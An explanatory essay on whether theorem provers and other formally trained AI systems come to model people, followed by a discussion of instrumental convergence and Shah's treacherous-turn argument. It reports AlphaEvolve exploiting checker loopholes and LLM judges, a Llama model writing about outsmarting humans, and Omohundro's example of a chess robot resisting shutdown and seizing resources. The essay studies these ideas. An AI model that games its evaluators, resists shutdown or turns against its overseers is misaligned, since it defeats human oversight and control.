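A formal proof only has to pass a program's check of each step, whereas a mathematics paper has to persuade its readers. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a strict symbolic language, and a small core program, the *kernel*, accepts or rejects the proof. Proving a theorem in Lean is therefore a *strictly formal task*, one whose rules and test of success are stated entirely in symbols.

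Strictly formal tasks do escape the pressure to model people, but the systems that perform them often don't. If x is the theorem, p is a candidate proof and H is everything anyone knows about people, then

P(accept | x, p, H) = P(accept | x, p)

Whether the kernel accepts a proof depends only on x and p, so information about people can help a system find a proof but can't get an invalid one accepted. Whether a system has such information depends mostly on its training. In purely formal training, the problems, examples and feedback all come from the rules, so the system has almost nothing to build a model of humans from. But developers usually train strong provers on human writing, so these provers may contain models of humans that their task doesn't require.

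### Learning from axioms alone

Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) came close to purely formal training with Minimo, an agent described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Minimo starts from a few axioms and a language model whose parameters are set at random, so it has not been trained on any text. They trained separate agents in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), arithmetic, and group theory, a branch of algebra.

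Like Minimo, AlphaZero learned from rules alone, but the rules of chess define what counts as winning. The axioms of arithmetic don't determine which statements are worth proving, so Minimo has to set its own problems. Its training repeats four steps.

1. The model writes 200 conjectures. At each point, a program works out which symbols could come next in a well-formed statement, and the model chooses among them. Even an untrained model therefore writes valid statements, though many are false.
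2. The agent searches for a proof of each conjecture. The search program lists the legal steps, and the model estimates which of them are promising.
3. The agent keeps everything it has proved, including by accident. If it fails to prove 2 + 1 = 0 but proves 2 + 1 = 3 along the way, it saves the second statement as a solved problem.
4. The model trains on these proofs and learns to write conjectures that are hard but provable.

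A conjecture counts as harder the less likely the model considered its proof. Suppose a proof has three steps, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the whole proof had a probability of 0.01. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the proof has a probability of 0.2, and a conjecture that needs it no longer counts as hard. The agent therefore has to keep finding harder problems. The accidental proofs were essential, because the agents proved only 10 to 20 per cent of their first conjectures. Without them, the agents ended up setting themselves only easy problems.

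Over five rounds of training, the proofs of the agents' own conjectures grew longer in all three subjects.

| Subject | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 | 5.00 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Poesia and colleagues also tested the agents on theorems that people had chosen: 35 from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. The agents proved more of these theorems as training went on, although they never trained on them. Only the final arithmetic agent could prove that adding m to the number after n gives the number after n + m, which requires induction on the right variable. The agents therefore got better at problems that interest people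 without any information about people's interests.

Leaving people out doesn't prevent Minimo from proving any theorem, because nothing in arithmetic implies anything about people. By contrast, a mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime has to give up part of ordinary arithmetic.

Minimo is still very weak at mathematics. It can't reuse its results, so it has to prove everything from the axioms, which can make proofs exponentially longer. Its conjectures became harder mostly by becoming longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof was "if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))", where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged. The proof takes nine steps, and the result seems unlikely to be useful to anyone.

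Poesia and colleagues suggest that a better agent would build a library of results, perhaps guided by some measure of how useful or interesting they are. The choice of measure affects whether the agent needs to model humans. A program can count how often a theorem shortens later proofs without knowing anything about mathematicians, but it would need information about mathematicians to predict which theorems they will find deep.

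### Where people enter AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a much stronger prover from Google DeepMind, combines a search like AlphaZero's with a network of 3 billion parameters (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The network receives the current state of a proof in Lean and suggests *tactics*, short commands that change what remains to be proved. The system loses one point for each tactic, which favors short proofs, and Lean determines when a proof is complete. Nobody grades the reasoning, so the feedback depends only on results, and Garrabrant and Shah expected such feedback to carry little information about people. However, AlphaProof uses human material at almost every stage.

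| Stage | What the system uses | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) | Public code and mathematical writing |
| Imitation | About 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the next tactic | Human proofs from Mathlib, Lean's shared library |
| Collecting problems | About 80 million statements in Lean | Translated from about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
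| Reinforcement learning | Its own proofs and disproofs | A tenth of the training examples still come from Mathlib |
| Extra training for one hard problem | Hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem | A language model writes many of them, following 791 curated examples |
| Final check | The kernel's verdict | Nowhere, apart from the rules of Lean |

In the imitation stage, AlphaProof learns to predict which tactic a Mathlib contributor used in a given proof state. This is a narrow behavioural model, much like Maia's model of chess players. Reinforcement learning then reinforces tactics that lead to a complete proof, whether or not a person would have tried them. The Mathlib examples probably keep the network somewhat closer to human habits, as the penalty in Diplodocus did in Diplomacy.

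Collecting the problems takes the most knowledge of people, because contest problems in English leave a lot for the reader to fill in. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. A version of DeepMind's language model Gemini trained on these translated the rest. In a test on 50 problems typical of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), its translations were right 60 per cent of the time.

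Mistranslated problems did less harm than one might expect, because they are still well-formed statements that AlphaProof can learn from by proving or disproving them. For training, it evidently doesn't matter much whether each statement means what the problem's author intended.

Kumar and Garrabrant give theorem proving as an example of a task independent of humans. They argue that developers who want to avoid human models must turn useful tasks into tasks of this kind, either by themselves or with systems that don't model humans. AlphaProof's developers did not meet this condition, since their translator was a language model trained on human text. But the prover receives only the translated symbols, so in principle a developer could keep the human model in the translator and out of the prover, as long as the prover had not also learned from human text.

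It is hard to tell how much that would reduce performance. Hubert and colleagues call pretraining an essential foundation, because there are far fewer formal proofs than ordinary texts to learn from. With two minutes of computing on a single chip per problem, the trained AlphaProof solved 33.2 per cent of a set of past IMO problems, and with extra training on variants it solved 58.3 per cent. At the 2024 IMO it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Minimo's longest proofs of its own conjectures had 11 steps. But the main stage of AlphaProof's reinforcement learning alone took the equivalent of 4,000 specialised chips running for 20 days, so human data can't account for all of the difference between the two systems.

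### A "zero data" system that mentions people

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to train language models without problems written by humans. Their system writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The system then has to work out the output, a possible input or the program from the other two. The computer runs the code again to check the answer.

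One model both sets the problems and solves them. If it solves a problem in a fraction r of its attempts, the reward for setting that problem is

1 − r if 0 < r < 1, and 0 otherwise

A problem solved in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75, while one that the model always or never solves earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on coding problems it had written itself.

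"Zero data" refers only to this last stage of training. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen and Llama models, which had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. Traces of that text turned up during the formal tasks. One model switched from English to Chinese mid-sentence while explaining a program.

At step 132 of training, the Llama model produced a more worrying trace. While planning a new problem, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment". They saw several such passages from the model and concluded that this kind of training still needs oversight.

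The model's talk of outsmarting humans is weak evidence that it had a goal of doing so. No person attempted the problems, so outsmarting people could not have raised its reward. The people who wrote the instructions also told the model that a "test subject" would receive the problem, which was meant to be an I.Q. test. A language model trained on text about tests and clever machines could easily respond to those instructions by talking about outsmarting humans.

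The passage shows that a formal task with automatic feedback doesn't necessarily remove what a model has already learned about people. Minimo could not have produced it because its conjectures can contain only mathematical symbols and the word "human" never appeared in its training.

### Research mathematics in October 2026

The largest recent collection of mathematics by an AI system is only partly formal. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and nobody had independently verified the claims. A single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all the results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results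 from unreleased frontier AI model*.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean. According to the article, the number in its title is lower because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release over a sign error in a proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign, but a human reader can miss one in an otherwise convincing argument. Success for the results without a Lean version still depends on whether mathematicians accept the argument, so writing these manuscripts is not a strictly formal task. Unlike training on Lean's proof checks, training a model on mathematicians' verdicts would reward it for learning what convinces them.

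The model also writes papers in English, so it has almost certainly learned from human text. Purely formal training has not produced anything comparable so far. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release say that machine-made arguments don't remove the need for human understanding and collective checking, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

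### What the choice of problems reveals

Human information can reach a formal task through the training text, the choice of problems, the checker and the machine that runs it. The training text carries by far the most, and a developer can remove it, as Poesia and colleagues did. A system trained without any text can still receive human information through the other three channels.

People who set contest problems tend to like tidy answers. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible answers, and half of all contest answers fall among 10 tidy values such as 0, 1 and 2. (These numbers are invented.) A system that doesn't know this faces an uncertainty of log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. A system that knows it gives each tidy value a probability of 1/20 and each of the other 990 values a probability of 1/1,980, so its uncertainty is

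½ log₂ 20 + ½ log₂ 1,980 ≈ 7.64 bits

Knowing what problem-setters like saves about 2.3 bits per guess. In practice, this raises the system's chance of finding the right answer within ten guesses from 1 per cent to 50 per cent.

Guessing the right answer can save work, but the system still has to prove it. The kernel checks the proof by the same rules whether the answer is 2 or 617, and however the system came to suspect that answer. At the 2024 IMO, four of the problems AlphaProof was given asked for an answer as well as a proof. Gemini suggested hundreds of candidates, including the right answer to all four problems, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then proved three of the right answers but never found a proof for the fourth, which was the answer to a combinatorics problem.

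Puzzles can carry information about their designers, as Kumar and Garrabrant expected. A simple example is a designer's preference for tidy answers. A system can exploit this preference by using a list of common answers as a statistical proxy, without representing anyone's taste.

The fact that somebody set a problem is also informative. A contest problem almost always has a solution that a good student can find in a few hours, whereas a statement written at random may be false or have no short proof. AlphaProof's training made this clue less useful, because many of the translations were wrong and the system had to try to disprove statements as well as prove them.

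An experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can help to know that a solution exists. The experiment used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes many variations of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. One task was to find a small *Nikodym set* in a grid of q² points. For every point in the grid, the set must contain all the other points on some line through that point.

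Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to construct one. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually reached the full number. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is about 1 million, while q log q is about 94,000.

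The hint was a fact about what mathematicians had already achieved. AlphaEvolve also always did much better when an expert in the subject wrote its instructions. This makes OpenAI's published results harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the prompts contained hints. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company's advisers had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, but according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI did not publish its own.

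### Loopholes in the checker

A checker contains information about people when its author has made a mistake in it. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the checker instead of solving the problem. For example, some checkers tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

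Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is exactly 0 at all eleven points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, and at x = 0.05 it reaches −1. If negative values improve the score, a search will tend to find functions like this one.

A person's shortcut created the loophole, but a system can exploit it without modeling that person. The search only has to try many programs and keep those with high scores. As with the magnetic field at CERN, once the system can observe the evaluator's scores directly, information about the person behind them adds nothing.

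A model of humans could still help a system that can make only a few attempts. Suppose an evaluator has a flaw in one of 1,000 places, and half the time programmers leave such a flaw in one of the same 10 places. A system that can make only 10 attempts has a 50 per cent chance of finding the flaw if it knows about programmers' habits and a 1 per cent chance if it doesn't. A system that can try all 1,000 places will find the flaw either way. AlphaEvolve can make a great many attempts, but its language model was trained on a lot of human code, so it may also have used some knowledge of common mistakes.

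METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security test seemed to be acting mainly to understand the scorer. A scorer is a program, so an agent can study it without studying its author, though it may look first for mistakes that programmers commonly make.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models. A task that uses such a model as a judge is not strictly formal. The judge was trained on human text, so it may accept arguments that would fool a careless reader. A system that learns to write such arguments may end up with something close to a model of careless readers, even if no person ever sees the arguments.

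Lean's kernel is much harder to exploit, but Hubert and colleagues still took precautions. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and AlphaProof's search uses a similar private placeholder while it works on part of a problem. A separate final check runs the complete proof through the standard version of Lean and confirms that it depends only on Lean's three usual axioms.

The kernel's check can't detect a mistake in the formal statement of the theorem. If a translator leaves out a condition and makes a hard problem trivial, the kernel will correctly accept a trivial proof. The prover would then benefit from the mistake without any information about whether a human or a machine made it, or even that it was a mistake. Because of this risk, experts translated the 2024 IMO problems by hand.

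### The machine that runs the task

A formal task also has to run on a physical machine, which may respond to things the task's description leaves out. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002) describes an attempt to breed an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A program varied the connections between transistors on a real circuit board and kept the variants whose output came closest to the desired signal. One successful circuit was a radio receiver rather than an oscillator. It used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers.

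Bird and Layzell had specified only the output, not the use of radio waves from computers. The computers were there because people were working in the laboratory, so the circuit depended on a trace of human activity, much as the beam energy at CERN depended on the trains. But the circuit had no model of the people or their computers. A simulation of it would have had no radio waves to pick up unless somebody had programmed them in.

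Software is better protected, because computer designers work hard to keep a program's results independent of the hardware's surroundings. But timing can still affect results. AlphaProof's environment stops any tactic that exceeds a time limit. On a shared computer, a slow tactic might therefore succeed at night and fail on a busy afternoon, so its success would be very weakly correlated with working hours. The network could learn little more from this than to avoid slow tactics, since it sees the state of the proof but not the time. Lean can also limit a tactic by counting computational steps instead of seconds, and if that were the only limit, the correlation would disappear.

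## Whether learning about people is a convergent instrumental goal

An aim is *instrumentally convergent* if it is useful for achieving most final goals, the things an agent might want for their own sake. A system that only proves theorems gains little from knowing about people. But if it had goals of its own, it might want more computers to prove theorems on, and people own the computers. It would then have a reason to study people even though neither its task nor its training data gave it one.

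The idea of convergent instrumental goals goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to stop people from switching it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. For similar reasons, it will try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

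Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name. His thesis is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people because it averts trouble whatever they want from life, but they have no drive to do it.

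Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals contains self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Knowledge of people is not on the list, and it is not among the drives in Omohundro's talk. Omohundro expects systems to have a drive to model themselves. Bostrom comes closer to including knowledge of people when he writes that agents will tend to value many kinds of information. Such knowledge would also serve other goals on his list. For example, Omohundro's chess robot can't do much to avoid being unplugged unless it has some idea of who might unplug it and when.

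### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put part of this argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into n regions, each in some state sᵢ. At each step an agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its resources determine which actions are available. Its utility is a sum over regions,

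U(s) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(sᵢ)

and it chooses whichever feasible strategy gives the final state with the highest utility. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if Uᵢ is the same in every state of that region.

Suppose an agent cares only about how many digits of pi a laboratory calculates and is indifferent to a nearby town. It starts with 10 units of energy. Covering the town with solar panels uses 4 units, and the panels then produce 10. The laboratory ends up with 16 units instead of 10, so the agent will cover the town if the laboratory can use the extra energy. If it can't, the agent has no preference between covering the town and leaving it alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent will generally take resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to, and that it will trade with others only while trade yields more than force or other means would.

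The model makes strong assumptions. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, and extra resources never do harm. Most importantly for the question about people, a fixed rule determines each region's next state from its present state and the agent's action, and the agent picks the best strategy under those rules. In effect, the agent already knows what the townspeople will do about the panels. Because the model gives the agent as much knowledge of people as its description of the town allows, the model can't show that an agent would acquire that knowledge itself.

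Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent technology as a resource, and one could treat knowledge of people the same way. The agent would then acquire this knowledge if doing so took few other resources and its best strategy included an action that required the knowledge. The theorem doesn't establish whether the best strategy includes such an action, because that depends on the agent's goal and situation.

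### Useful, sought or learned in training

The statement that capable systems will learn about people for instrumental reasons can mean that knowledge of people is useful for most goals, that agents with goals will seek this knowledge, or that training will produce it even in systems that have no goals.

Knowledge about people can be useful to an agent that doesn't seek it. Most people would do better at almost anything if they knew more psychology, but few study it, because they have other things to do. Karvonen's chess-playing language model learned to estimate players' skill because this improved its predictions, but nothing suggests that learning about them was one of its goals.

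Standard models of the value of information give some support to the claim that learning about people is useful. As Bostrom points out, information never has negative value in these models, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Its value is zero if it will never affect a decision. He also warns that these models assume nobody else can see what the agent knows. This assumption often fails in dealings with people. A seller who finds out that a buyer has read her private emails may refuse to deal with him, leaving him worse off than if he had not read them.

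### When studying people is worth the time

Suppose a program's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible before a deadline T hours away. It runs on one computer and may ask a manager once for a second, equally fast one. If it asks now, the manager will agree with probability 0.5. If it stops calculating for 10 hours to study her past decisions, it can write a request that she will accept with probability 0.9. Measured in hours of work by one computer, its expected output is

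ask now: T + 0.5T = 1.5T

study first: (T − 10) + 0.9(T − 10) = 1.9(T − 10)

Studying the manager before asking is better only if T, the time the program has left, is more than 47.5 hours. A program with a day left should therefore just ask, while one with a year left should study her first, even though its goal has nothing to do with her.

The threshold depends on how long learning takes. If studying her decisions takes one hour instead of ten, it is worthwhile for any deadline beyond 4.75 hours. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal for which knowledge isn't worth the resources it takes to acquire. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. A program that optimizes only for its next step, like the short-sighted agents in the work on world models, has a deadline too close for any study to be worthwhile.

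The value of learning about people also depends on what actions the program can take. If it can output digits but can't send requests, nothing it learns about the manager will change what it does, so the value of the information is zero. This protection depends on the limit holding. Omohundro expects a powerful system to treat such barriers as problems to solve, and knowing about the people who maintain them would then be useful again.

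Some goals can also be achieved without anything that people control. If the program needs only the first million digits, one computer is enough and the manager's decision doesn't matter. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, for example, could keep using them to check that it really has 32. But this holds only if the agent gives up nothing that matters to get them and values each tiny increase in certainty. An agent designed to stop once it is 99.9 per cent sure would have no use for them.

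How often knowledge of people is useful depends on which goals are considered. Some knowledge of people is almost certain to be useful to an agent that pursues an open-ended goal on Earth for years, because people control most of the electricity, computers and land, and can switch machines off. It usually isn't useful for predicting one protein's shape or proving one theorem.

### Shah's argument about resources

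Shah used this kind of reasoning when he and Garrabrant discussed STEM AI, which would learn only science. A system that knows nothing about people can't carry out a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to turn against its makers. Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than people, but not for far more capable ones. His argument has five steps.

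1. A sufficiently capable STEM AI may have goals. Shah thought this was reasonable to worry about, though perhaps not to assume.
2. A system with goals may want more resources.
3. Those resources are in the outside world, so the system has a reason to learn about that world.
4. The outside world contains a lot of people, so the system could start learning about them, and a very capable one could do so quickly.
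5. It could then use what it had learned to carry out a treacherous turn.

Each step is only a possibility, so the conclusion may not be very likely even if every step is plausible. If, for illustration, each of the five steps had a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a probability of about 0.17, which would still be far too high to ignore.

The third step also requires the system to believe already that there may be an outside world with something useful in it. Otherwise it can't value information about that world. A system that has only ever solved differential equations might have no such idea. A more capable one could get the idea from small clues, just as the physicists at CERN worked out from a magnetic field that people were disturbing their experiment. The argument gets stronger as the system becomes more capable.

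Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such a system forever. Developers might use it only until it produced technology that made a safer approach possible. His example, which he called silly, was inventing a brain scanner and a vast supercomputer so that people could run copies of human minds to work on the remaining problems. He added that human values have to shape the future at some point, and a system that knows nothing about people can't help with that. Shah agreed that nobody needs the most intelligent system possible. He was willing to postpone the problem, although this worried him a little.

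On this reply, Shah's argument holds for extremely capable systems, but developers don't have to build them. The reply works if a system can become capable enough to invent the technology before it becomes capable enough to study people unprompted. Neither of them offered a way to tell how capable a system must be to do either. If inventing the technology takes years of work with many computers, the system will have a long-term goal that requires many resources, and knowledge of people is useful for such goals.

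A listener added that a system that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its sandbox without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant thought that reasoning about agents was already frightening, though less so than reasoning about people. He was also unsure whether a system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents. He said that if it couldn't, many plans for safe AI would fail, and that this uncertainty was a big part of a gap in his understanding.

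### What the critics' arguments leave standing

Philosophers have attacked convergence arguments mainly because people use them to argue that advanced AI will probably cause a catastrophe. Not all of their objections apply equally well to the much weaker claim that such systems will learn about people.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two parts of Bostrom's thesis. Something may be valuable for an agent to have without being rational for it to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to pursue it because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to improve its own mind. The distinction also applies to knowledge of people, since the program with a day left should not study its manager. The best reply is that such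 knowledge is often far easier to get than a billion dollars, especially for a system with internet access.

Gallow also asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He gives every way the world could be its own independently drawn value. These desires are equally likely to favour either of any two actions, so an agent choosing whether to study people is as likely to do so as not. With more than two options, Gallow finds some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance. This bias can be small. Suppose one of three options has a certain outcome and each of the others leads to one of two equally likely outcomes. If the values are drawn from a normal distribution, the agent picks the certain option about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random choice. He finds no bias towards cognitive enhancement, the item on Bostrom's list closest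 to learning about people.

This is a serious objection to the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek knowledge of people. But random desires include strong preferences about the act of learning. They assign separate values to a world where the program studied its manager and a world where it didn't, even if it calculated the same digits in both. Most goals that developers try to give a system concern results, so the system would be indifferent between those two worlds, and free information that improved the results would be worth having. The defence therefore depends on an assumption about which goals AI systems will have, so it no longer covers almost every possible goal.

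Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Such scruples are much less of an obstacle to learning, because reading about people needn't harm anyone. They do matter for the last step of Shah's argument, where the system uses what it has learned against people.

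Thorstad also objects that many power-seeking theorems are about agents with little moral understanding, whereas existing systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. If he is right, this weakens the prediction of catastrophe but supports the prediction that capable systems will model people, because a system needs some model of what people value to predict what they will judge to be wrong.

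Another of Thorstad's objections does weaken the claim about people. The theorems assume very little about the designers of AI systems, so they don't show what will happen given the choices designers actually make. A designer who wants to avoid human models can give a system short tasks, few possible actions and no information about people, each of which makes learning about people less worthwhile. Sharadin (2024) criticises convergence arguments using accounts of what it means to promote a goal but, like Thorstad, targets their worrying conclusions about human survival.

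A related objection is that convergence depends on an AI's psychology as well as on the world, where "psychology" loosely means everything that affects how the AI chooses its next action. The world determines which plans would work and what a safer plan would require, but the AI's goals, habits and constraints determine which plan it picks. Even if most plans that would achieve some difficult goal are dangerous, this doesn't show that an AI will choose a dangerous one unless it picks among successful plans more or less at random.

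A planner can sometimes use extra resources instead of learning about people. For example, a transit planner can study how residents travel and run the right number of trains. The planner can also run twice as many trains as anyone is likely to need, which costs more but requires much less information about residents. An AI with a strong aversion to studying people might choose the more wasteful plan.

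When nearly all successful plans share a feature, we can usually predict that feature without knowing much about the planner. Similarly, someone who closes a door between two equal containers of gas will find very nearly half the particles on each side, even though a device that opened and closed the door for individual particles could produce an uneven split. If almost every workable plan for a task depends on how people will react, most AI systems that succeed at the task will use information about people. But this condition has to be shown for each task. It plausibly holds for building a new railway, but it doesn't hold for writing a proof in Lean.

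### A shop that depended on its customers

In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI system's success depended on people. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting the prices and answering customers' messages. Its goal was to make a profit, but the value of the business fell from about $1,000 to just under $800.

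Many of the AI's losses came from how it dealt with customers. They talked it into giving out discount codes, and it gave some items away. It offered Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, even though one of them pointed out that they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When somebody offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

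The experiment confirms that knowledge of customers is useful to a shopkeeper. It can't show whether a system would acquire such knowledge because its goal required it, since Claude had learned an enormous amount about people from human text before the experiment began. If anything, it shows that a system can have a model of people and fail to use it for its goal. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to do what customers asked.

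The case also shows that the instrumental argument matters less for current language models than for a STEM AI, because language models learned about people in training. Thorstad distinguishes what training rewards from what a system itself comes to optimise. A system rewarded for producing humanlike text may develop complex internal representations whether or not it has goals of its own.

### Agents that had to learn about others

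A better test would check whether agents that start out knowing nothing about others learn about them because it helps. In 2019, DeepMind researchers described agents that learned to play a Capture the Flag video game from scratch, in teams with and against other agents. They found single units in a trained network that became active when a teammate was holding a flag. Nobody had told the agents to keep track of their teammates, but doing so presumably helped them win. This is weak evidence that the agents modeled others, because registering what a teammate is doing now is easier than predicting what they will do next.

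Kamal Ndousse and colleagues tested the question more directly in 2021. They placed learning agents in simple simulated worlds alongside experts that could already earn rewards there. The agents could have done better by watching the experts, but in most circumstances ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach them to do so. They began to learn from the experts only after the researchers restricted the training environment and added a second training target, predicting what came next.

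Information about others was therefore useful to these agents, but they did not learn to use it in training until the researchers helped. One likely reason is that an agent must already be able to interpret an expert's movements before watching the expert brings any reward. Early, clumsy attempts to follow the expert may earn less reward than exploring, so training has nothing to reinforce. Training on prediction avoids this problem because every small improvement in a forecast reduces the error.

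Systems trained to predict behaviour are the most likely to develop models of the people or programs behind it. This fits the chess results, since Karvonen trained his model only on prediction. The experiments give less reason to expect such models in systems trained only to achieve some other goal, since agents may miss useful facts about others even when those others are visible. Shah's argument concerns much more capable systems, which could work out for themselves that people were worth studying. Experiments on agents in small simulated worlds provide little evidence about such systems.
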